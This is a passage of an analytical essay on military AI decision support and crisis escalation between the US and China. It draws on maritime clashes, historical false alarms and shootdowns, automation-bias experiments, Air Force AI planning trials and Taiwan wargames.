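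In 2001 neither side had other forces ready to strike, so Beijing's 12-hour silence was frustrating but did not put any American base at risk. The same silence would be far more dangerous if American staff had to decide within minutes whether a collision was the start of an attack.

### Boats, batons and water cannon

In the South China Sea, crews have even less time than the pilots' superiors did, and the first move is often ambiguous. In August 2025 a Chinese warship and a Chinese coast guard cutter collided near Scarborough Shoal while trying to drive off a Philippine patrol ship, the BRP Suluan. An Arabic-language Euronews report said the Suluan's crew offered medical help by radio and got no reply. The Philippine military chief said the warship had been trying to ram the Suluan. China's coast guard blamed the Philippines for the confrontation and did not mention the collision.

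A few seconds of steering determined that the Chinese warship hit another Chinese ship and not the Suluan. If it had hit the Suluan, Manila and Washington would have had to decide whether this was an armed attack under their treaty. Collision-warning software on the bridge might have helped both Chinese crews, but a tool that found a faster course for intercepting the Suluan would have made a collision more likely.

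The next serious clash was fought with poles near the BRP Sierra Madre, a grounded Second World War landing ship that the Philippines uses as an outpost on Second Thomas Shoal. At about 9:15 on 20 July 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship launched a small boat near the outpost. In the Philippine account, reported in Anadolu's *China rejects Philippine assault allegations* (2026), Filipino personnel repeatedly asked the boat to leave before a Chinese crew member hit one of them on the head with a wooden baton. China's coast guard said the Filipinos had approached at high speed and struck first, in a statement published as Global Times' *Philippines provokes confrontation near Ren’ai Jiao* (2026).

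Both sides had video, but their accounts still differed. More cameras and faster image analysis might establish who struck first, but each government would still claim that the other's boat had no right to be there. The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guardsman Hits Philippine Sailor in the Head in Latest Clash* (2026) reports that a Filipino soldier lost a thumb at the shoal in 2024 and that Chinese crews brought boats with mounted machine guns in 2025. With those guns there, a scuffle could turn deadly before any headquarters knew it had begun.

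Three days later, a Chinese coast guard vessel fired a water cannon at a Philippine fisheries ship at Scarborough Shoal, according to The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026). CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* found that China shifted its most aggressive actions from Second Thomas Shoal to Scarborough in 2025. Forecasting software trained on that pattern would have predicted the water cannon incident but might have underestimated the risk at Second Thomas, where someone was hurt.

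### Unanswered calls

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called a mistake, and Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. The two defence ministries set up their own line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and China refused. That August, Philippine diplomats tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts during a water cannon incident at Second Thomas Shoal.

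The equipment was not the main obstacle in these cases. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before the leadership has agreed on a position, and some have argued that dependable crisis lines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. AI could shorten the wait for an agreed position by helping staff establish the facts, but it would not change a decision to stay silent.

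Communication improved somewhat in September 2024, when Paparo spoke by video with the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. After a collision, a working link between theatre commanders could be more useful than a line between presidents. But one scheduled call during a calm period does not show that either commander would answer in a crisis.

The newest proposal concerns AI itself. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 disappointed the American delegation because the Chinese side treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the subject "SI", for super intelligence, while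 China's State Council called it AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development on 12 November.

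Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mostly with software that does damage without orders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. He said each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

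A channel of this kind would help if an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese port and Beijing suspected an attack. It is less clear that anyone would use it when decision support makes a routine error. If software labels a ferry as a troopship and an officer sends a destroyer after it, the officer does not know that an AI incident has happened. By the time staff find the mistake, the destroyer's movements may have alarmed the other side.

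### Two missile alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre outside Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

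Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alert, and a faster computer would have produced the same false alert sooner. But much of this account comes from Petrov's later interviews, and even if he had reported an attack, generals and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch Soviet missiles.

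In the second case, the alarm reached the president. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radar before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase that linked him to Russia's nuclear forces and consulted his military chiefs. Within about ten minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch.

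Norway had told Russia about the rocket weeks ahead, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. The analyst's note about the school at Minab likewise did not reach the people who needed it. Software that relayed Norway's message to the radar crews could have ended the 1995 alarm in its first minute. Faster tracking would also have helped, because the rocket's path showed that it was not a threat.

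Warning crews around the western Pacific may have faced a similar problem in November 2026. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that a Chinese submarine had fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into mainland China during the unannounced drills. Anyone who detected the launch would have had minutes to work out where the missile was going, during an operation whose purpose was already disputed.

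### An airliner and two fighters

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis air-defence system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was a military aircraft descending towards the ship. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

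CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) stresses the strain on the crew of the USS Vincennes when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They were already in a gun battle, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the Stark, the year before. The crew seem to have misread the data rather than weighed and rejected it, so this was not quite algorithm aversion. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, concluded that the same aircraft posed no threat.

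CSET says Aegis worked correctly, while *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accident to the way the Navy acquired and developed the system. Both views are defensible, because correct data can still be hard to read. The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A clearer display might have saved the airliner even if Rogers had no extra time.

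In the 2003 Iraq war, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system trusted incorrect information from it. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado returning to base as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and shot the aircraft down. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had few ways to check what they were firing at. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the theatre, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures in CNAS's *Patriot Wars*.

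The crews also faced the earlier problem of false alarms outnumbering true ones when real attacks are rare. Brookings, citing an official review, reports that the first 30 days of the war saw 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to stop. Suppose, for simplicity, that each flight passed a battery once. If the software mistook one aircraft in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms. Even if it also detected all nine real attacks, only 9 of its 50 alarms, or 18%, would have been right.

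Patriot had missed a real attack in February 1991, when an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had run for about 100 hours without a restart, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second. The missile travelled more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky and raised no alarm for the operators to question. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

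| Case | Who decided | Time available | What the system indicated | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Duty officer | Minutes | Five missiles, wrongly | Rejected the warning |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | President and military chiefs | About 10 minutes | An unidentified rocket | Waited for its path |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Ship's captain | Under 4 minutes | A climbing civilian aircraft, correctly | Misread it and fired |
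| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Battery crew | About 1 minute | An incoming missile, wrongly | Accepted it and fired |

### The same automation in two services

CSET compares Aegis and Patriot because the two systems can do nearly the same things. In the most manual setting, operators identify each radar contact from its position, speed and signals. In the next setting, the system identifies contacts by itself. It can also pick out the threats and leave the firing to people. In the most automatic setting, it fires unless someone stops it.

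The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 war encouraged confidence in the system. Operators came to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode, and the human check failed because a person confirmed the wrong classification.

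The Navy chose to rely more on its sailors than on automation. Several sailors help identify an aircraft even when Aegis can do it alone, and they are trained to expect that parts of the system may fail. These safeguards did not prevent the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. Under a 1991 Navy manual, crews should send aircraft to look at a contact that does not identify itself, but assume it is an enemy if time is short. With such a rule, less time to decide leads directly to more shooting.

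The comparison covers two services and a few accidents, in different wars and against different threats, so it cannot show which approach is safer. It does show that the software's capabilities alone don't predict how people will use it. American and Chinese headquarters could buy nearly identical decision support and make opposite mistakes with it. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the software would have helped the Patriot crews but might have made things worse on the Vincennes.

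### What the record leaves out

The cases fit the view that shorter decision time matters most for crews, who had seconds or minutes while leaders usually had hours or days. The nuclear alarms are the exception, because an intercontinental missile can reach its target in about half an hour. Leaders still had to deal with the results of crews' hurried decisions, as Washington and Tehran did after the captain of the USS Vincennes, with four minutes to decide, shot down an Iranian airliner.

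The cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such mistakes happen. Inquiries examine shootdowns rather than the thousands of contacts that crews identified correctly with the system's help, which makes automated air defence look worse than it is. Nuclear false alarms have the opposite bias. People retell the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 because they ended well, and if one had led to nuclear war, few people might have survived to record it. Governments may keep other close calls secret.

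None of these confrontations involved modern AI on both sides. When Prueher spent 12 hours trying to reach someone in Beijing in 2001, no software was sending Washington a new list of targets every few minutes, and no American officer had reason to think that Chinese software was doing the same for Beijing. Both governments waited, and they could do so without much risk.

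## What experiments show about people who take advice from AI

Experiments can show how often people misuse the information a system gives them, which the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns cannot. Researchers control when the advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it. Two experiments have done this with a military task, and the US Air Force has run trials that compare AI tools with human planners.

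### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not change them to fit the results.

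Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After each answer a "team member" usually offered an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it.

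This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and they randomly made its advice right or wrong, which gave eight combinations. In a ninth condition, no advice arrived and the first answer was final.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed AI depended on their "AI background", an index that combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a limited background and 16% for those with the most.

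Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to question it.

However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and the curve includes all changes. The 16% figure could mean that the best-informed people judged the advice well, or that they were stubborn. A separate result favours the first explanation. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected an error, which is no better than chance when the advice is random. For those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. But the results at the upper end of the scale come from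 few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The task was also hard for most participants. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who does barely better than chance has good reason to listen to an adviser with a good reputation, so some of what looks like over-reliance was probably sensible.

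### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point. They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 volunteered and finished. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

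| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Answers changed, average across conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of the AI rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of the AI rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

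The paper gives two sets of switching rates. In the first, cadets changed their answers in 14% of all rounds with advice, and the public did so in 23%. The second set, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, is an average across the experimental conditions, and the paper does not specify which rounds it covers. Including the rounds without advice would lower the first pair by only about a ninth, so it cannot explain why the second pair is about half as large. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did.

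The rates of following wrong advice matter more for automation bias. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), but those totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Because cadets made so few errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, which is still below the likely range for the public.

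The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of the rounds counted. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not protect them from algorithm aversion.

The count behind that conclusion seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, although the paper describes it as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, the 236 cadets would have had about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the count is 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the count is 1,592. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these rounds. If the count does include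 rounds of agreement, many of the "rejections" came from people who were right from the start and kept their answer, and the 45% is little evidence of aversion. The finding about wrong advice is less affected, because people who switched to a wrong answer must have had a different one before.

Even if the count is right, participants who kept their answer did not necessarily distrust AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have been confident in their first judgement. The researchers also could not measure errors of omission, the kind that may have contributed to the Minab strike, because participants never had a chance to correct anything without advice.

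### Was it the training?

In one study, West Point cadets, who get lessons in working with AI, were more cautious about it than the public in some ways. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned the other way. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the result as an effect of training, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be trained or untrained, and they write that they cannot prove that training was the cause.

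The groups differed in many other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made many more people familiar with AI and its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but less clearly true of the decision to trust an algorithm. More of the cadets were men (72%, against 43% of the public), and more studied science or engineering. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

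Some of these differences cannot be the whole explanation. The cadets were much better at the task itself, which would make them harder to mislead, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, though not for country. In the same analysis, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This weakens the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, and it fits poorly with the earlier curve. The cause could be military training in general, the selection of cadets, the later date or something nobody measured.

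The Army could test the effect of the AI lessons by giving them to half of the next class before the test and to the other half afterwards. Until someone does this, the study supports only the claim that one group of future officers resisted wrong advice better than young civilians did. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

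### Battle plans in eight seconds

Identifying an aircraft is a yes-or-no question, but planners at a headquarters have to devise options. The US Air Force has tested AI tools for this in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team built software to choose a weapon for a target that staff had already identified. The developers watched crews do the job unaided, then compared those crews with crews that had the software.

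In Air Force targeting tests, AI tools produced options in about eight seconds, while operators took about 16 minutes, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The software offered ten options and the crews offered three, but not all of the software's options would have worked. In one kind of error, it chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

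The U.S. Department of War's release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* rated the software's accuracy "on par" with people's. It also mentioned a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, a rate that would have exceeded 90% after one adjustment. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder to catch and requires more expertise from the person checking.

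The third trial, in September 2025, involved a broader task. Seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on plans that combined, for example, aircraft, refuelling and cyber operations. The tools took less than a minute to produce a plan and people took about 19 minutes, according to Henley's Air Force press release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans.

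| | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a series of actions by several kinds of forces |
| Time for AI | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Usable options from AI | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tool |
| Usable options from people | No percentage published | 48% |

The third trial gave the software several advantages over people. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them one hour to solve unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of documents, but people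 forgot parts of them under pressure. The company with the best tool had converted the spreadsheets and text beforehand into a form its software could use.

In a real crisis over Taiwan, much of the data would arrive while staff worked, so no company could prepare it all in advance. Weather caused errors in the second trial. In the third, the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects themselves, and the 97% therefore does not show that developers had solved the problem with clouds. The published results also omit the other tools' scores. None of the six companies' tools was ready for use. Producing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a decision into a plan.

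The speed figures do not all agree either. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying the machines were 16 times as fast. The numbers may describe different tools or different parts of the task. With either figure, the trials agree with the evidence from Maven that software can prepare options far faster than staff can.

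The experiments show much less about how people use the time that AI saves. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, longer than the crews took to plan without help. In practice, the software ranks its options and the officer looks at the first few, so the software does part of the commander's job of choosing among them.

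Ohlund welcomed the chance to run several attacks at once, which would use the saved time to increase the tempo of operations. A Canadian participant, Captain Dennis Williams, hoped instead that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". The published results do not include how long commanders spent choosing between options with and without the software, a measurement that would show which man was right.

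Reports on later trials contain few figures. After a larger trial in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further sprint, reported in September 2026, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. The research lead, Elizabeth Frost, said the trial had shown that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention, but the release gives no figures. If her data show that operators used that attention to question the plans, that would be the best evidence so far that AI can leave more room for judgement.

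### Less time and harder pictures

The most useful experiment for the argument about escalation would change only the time available. In the last five of the ten rounds in the aircraft studies, participants had less time, but the picture also hid more of the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in these harder rounds. The increase could come from the shorter time, the hidden features or tiredness, since the harder rounds always came last.

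The effect also was not specific to AI. In the harder rounds, switching rose by 3.5 points when the adviser was an algorithm and by 4.1 when it was a human analyst. People who were less sure of what they had seen relied a little more on either adviser. The time limit applied to identifying the aircraft, which participants did before the advice arrived. A commander who gets a recommendation with 30 seconds left faces a different problem, because he or she has too little time to examine the advice itself.

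Horowitz and Kahn proposed no hypothesis about time pressure because they consider its effect well established. They write that earlier research suggests time constraints make automation bias more likely. That research supports the direction of the effect the argument assumes, but their own result gives no reason to expect a large one.

Relying more on software when time is short can be the right choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer identifies 80% of contacts correctly with ten minutes to decide but only 60% with ten seconds, while the software identifies 75%. When the two disagree, the officer should trust their own judgement if they have ten minutes and follow the software if they have ten seconds. An observer who saw reliance rise this sharply might call it bias, even though the officer was making the best choice available. Having less time still reduces accuracy, from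 80% to 75%, even when the officer relies on the software sensibly.

An experiment on time pressure should measure wrong decisions as well as reliance. In the third DASH trial, people worked under pressure and fewer than half of their plans were usable. The trial had no comparison group working without pressure, so the result could reflect stress, unfamiliar problems or lack of experience.

### Safeguards that experiments have tested

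One simple safeguard is to tell users how well a system has been tested. By the second of the two switching measures, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the matched public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the full sample of 9,000, the description made a difference of only about 1.7 percentage points for AI advice.

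Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and in real life it would be, if the description were true. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so cadets who paid attention to the label gained nothing from it. A stated level of confidence is only as reliable as the testing behind it. A label that was accurate in peacetime could also become false in a crisis, once an opponent jams or spoofs the data.

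People tend to check software less when it is more accurate, so greater accuracy may add little safety. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias among people whose tool was constantly accurate than among people whose tool varied. Suppose one tool is right 70% of the time and another 97%, as in the DASH results. Of 100 plans, the first produces 30 bad ones and the second 3. If a headquarters' wary staff catch 27 of the first tool's bad plans, 3 get through. If its staff trust the second tool and catch only one of its bad plans, 2 get through.

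The aircraft experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice, because their adviser was right only half the time. In a real headquarters, users would soon stop trusting a tool that bad. People who had worked for months with a tool that was nearly always right might follow its rare mistakes much more often than the 8% or 18% of the time found in the experiments.

Requiring people to check the advice independently looks more promising. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Adding a paragraph of reasons to each target on a screen might therefore increase users' trust without making them better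 informed.

The aircraft experiments included one such check, because everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice. A Maven operator who sees a yellow box around a vehicle is seeing the software's output before making a judgement. Designers could reverse this order by hiding the box until the operator has judged the image. Neither study compared the two orders, so their results can't be used to estimate how many errors this would prevent.

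This check would slow decisions. A targeting officer who approves a target every 45 seconds would fall to less than half that pace if he or she first looked at each plain image for a minute. Commanders who bought the software to gain speed would be tempted to switch the check off when they were busiest, which is also when errors would be most dangerous. They could keep it for a few decisions, such as any strike on Chinese territory, and let routine sorting go faster.

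Experience with a tool is a weaker safeguard. Operators in the third DASH trial were sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. According to the Air Force, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of its plans "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Starting from such a plan is sensible if there is time to fix the rest. But greater trust is an improvement only if operators trust good plans more than bad ones, and the trial's reported results do not show whether they did.

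### From a picture to a cabinet

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel do it, rather than White House officials. Their results therefore apply most directly to crews and watch officers, who also have to classify a contact in seconds. But the experiment only loosely resembles their work, because participants worked alone, had only a few minutes' experience with their adviser and lost nothing if they were wrong. A ship's crew works as a team, has trained with its system for years and could be hit by a missile if it hesitates.

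Staff at a theatre headquarters have more time and a less clearly defined question to answer. The DASH trials resemble their work more closely, but the judges assessed whether plans were viable and tactically valid, not whether they might start a war. Group procedures also matter more at this level. If standing orders tell staff to accept the software's ranking unless they can prove it wrong, Kahn and colleagues would not count the resulting errors as individual bias, and training individual officers would not prevent them. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams, and officers later in their careers. Neither aircraft study recruited PLA officers, and the urban Chinese adults in the first study are a poor substitute for them.

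A cabinet deciding whether China is rehearsing a blockade or starting one has no clear picture to check the advice against, but it has hours or days to decide and experienced people who disagree with one another. The stakes may also help, since Horowitz and Kahn cite research finding that people grow more cautious about algorithms as a decision becomes more important. That evidence suggests leaders would be less likely than survey participants to follow a machine's recommendation to attack.

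But leaders may not know which parts of a briefing came from a machine. Suppose software labels 100 harmless ships as military transports, and watch officers check each label. The officers would accept about 8 of the wrong labels if they erred as often as the cadets, and about 18 if they erred as often as the public. The headquarters' report would then list those ships as transports confirmed by an officer, and the president's briefing would include them in a Chinese build-up. Officials who would have questioned an algorithm would have no reason to question the briefing. An extra hour in the White House would help only if someone used it to check the original images.

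## What people did in wargames about Taiwan and AI

Cabinets and headquarters make decisions in groups, and their opponents respond. Wargames reproduce some of this. Players take the roles of officials or commanders in an invented crisis and choose what to do, and the organisers tell them what happens next. In an interview with Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a research centre where she directs wargaming, Jacquelyn Schneider listed the ingredients of a wargame as human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

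A game can show that a chain of events is plausible but not how likely it is, because the organisers choose the scenario and rarely run it often enough to count outcomes. The players can also explain why they took each step. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the value of a game played only once or twice lies partly in how players reach their decisions.

In 1964 senior officials of the Johnson administration played two games about Vietnam, Sigma I and II. According to Schneider, the games showed that military involvement would take a very long time to succeed and cost a great deal, and that gradual escalation would not work well. The officials recommended the same policies anyway. Sigma is a striking success for wargaming, but a single case does not show how often games are right.

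### Autonomy as a threat

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an exploratory game about conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much their systems could do without human approval, and they used these settings to signal resolve. Giving up human control can make a threat more credible, because if a ship will fire automatically at anything that crosses a line, the opponent cannot hope that a president will hold back.

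In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Something similar could happen off Taiwan if an uncrewed boat fired on a patrol that came too close and the other side's systems fired back within seconds, starting a battle that neither government had ordered or yet knew about.

RAND also concluded that machines would probably interpret human signals less well than people do, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. Targeting software may treat a destroyer that slows down to show restraint as an easier target. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation that discusses the game adds that machines will also have to deter one another.

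This was a single game, and RAND recommended running others with different scenarios. The result supports the claim that machine speed can cause escalation, but only for systems with authority to act. An officer using Maven still has to approve each strike, so the result applies to decision support mainly if leaders respond to short warning times by delegating the decision to fire in advance.

### Permission to fire

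Schneider's team has studied whether leaders would give that permission. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on a game played by 48 teams, with 214 players who had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, military service or government. The paper mainly compares these teams with language models playing the same scenario.

In the scenario, the United States announces in May 2026 that it will give Taiwan anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles, which could require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. In June China responds with large exercises that appear to simulate an invasion. Washington sends an aircraft carrier group towards the strait, and Chinese militia boats crowd around its ships. When a helicopter flies to help a destroyer with mechanical trouble, militia crews fire at it with light weapons. They hit nobody, and the American commander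 decides not to return fire.

By this point the crews are overworked and cannot respond quickly enough to all the boats and aircraft around them. The commander asks to switch on a new AI defence system that links the group's ships, distinguishes friend from foe and chooses targets. It can fire by itself or wait for a person to decide. Letting it fire by itself raises combat effectiveness by 25% to 30% because it engages targets faster.

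The players are deputy cabinet officials who must advise the president. He has told them to protect American lives first, limit damage to the ships second and avoid escalation third. These priorities can conflict, since the fastest defence may save sailors but also start a war.

The organisers told each team, at random, that the system's accuracy in tests was either 70–85% or 95–99%, and that its crew had either basic training or extensive practice under stress. Lamparth and colleagues found that neither difference significantly affected what teams recommended. In her interview, Schneider summarised the preliminary results from about 300 players as "people don't trust the AI". Players wanted machines to help, but they preferred some human oversight even when it made the defence less effective.

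Two explanations fit the players' choice to keep a person in control regardless of the system's accuracy. They may have been showing algorithm aversion by giving a very good system no more freedom than a poor one. Or they may have judged that even a very good system would make too many mistakes, since a single wrong shot could start a war with China. For example, a system that assessed 300 contacts during three days of incidents would get 90 wrong at 70% accuracy and still get 3 wrong at 99%.

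The sample was also small, so accuracy may matter even though the game showed no effect. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, about 24 heard that the system was very accurate and 24 that it was less so. Even if half of one group and 70% of the other had chosen to let the AI fire, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

A larger problem is that every team had the AI system, so the game can't show whether having AI changed people's choices, only whether a better or worse system did. Testing that would require some teams to face the same boats and aircraft with ordinary defences.

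### After the misfire

In the second move, the president has switched the system on, regardless of what the team recommended. After three days, a destroyer in the AI-linked group opens fire on militia boats and kills many of the people on board. All the teams learn that the system did not work as intended, but they receive different reports about China.

In one version, Beijing condemns the attack and announces exercises but calls for calm, and its boats withdraw. In the other, Xi Jinping has told colleagues the time is ripe for unification, according to intelligence reports, and China declares the seas around Taiwan to be its internal waters. This difference did affect the teams' choices. But the organisers varied the AI by changing only a test score, while they varied China's intentions by having it claim control of Taiwan's seas and airspace, so the result does not show that Chinese intentions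 matter more than AI.

Teams that were aggressive in the first move were also more likely to be aggressive in the second (94%, compared with 65% of teams that started with restraint). Both percentages are high partly because the researchers counted economic sanctions, intelligence gathering and "defend" as aggressive in the second move, and only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. They call this classification subjective and use it to compare players, not to measure how many teams wanted war.

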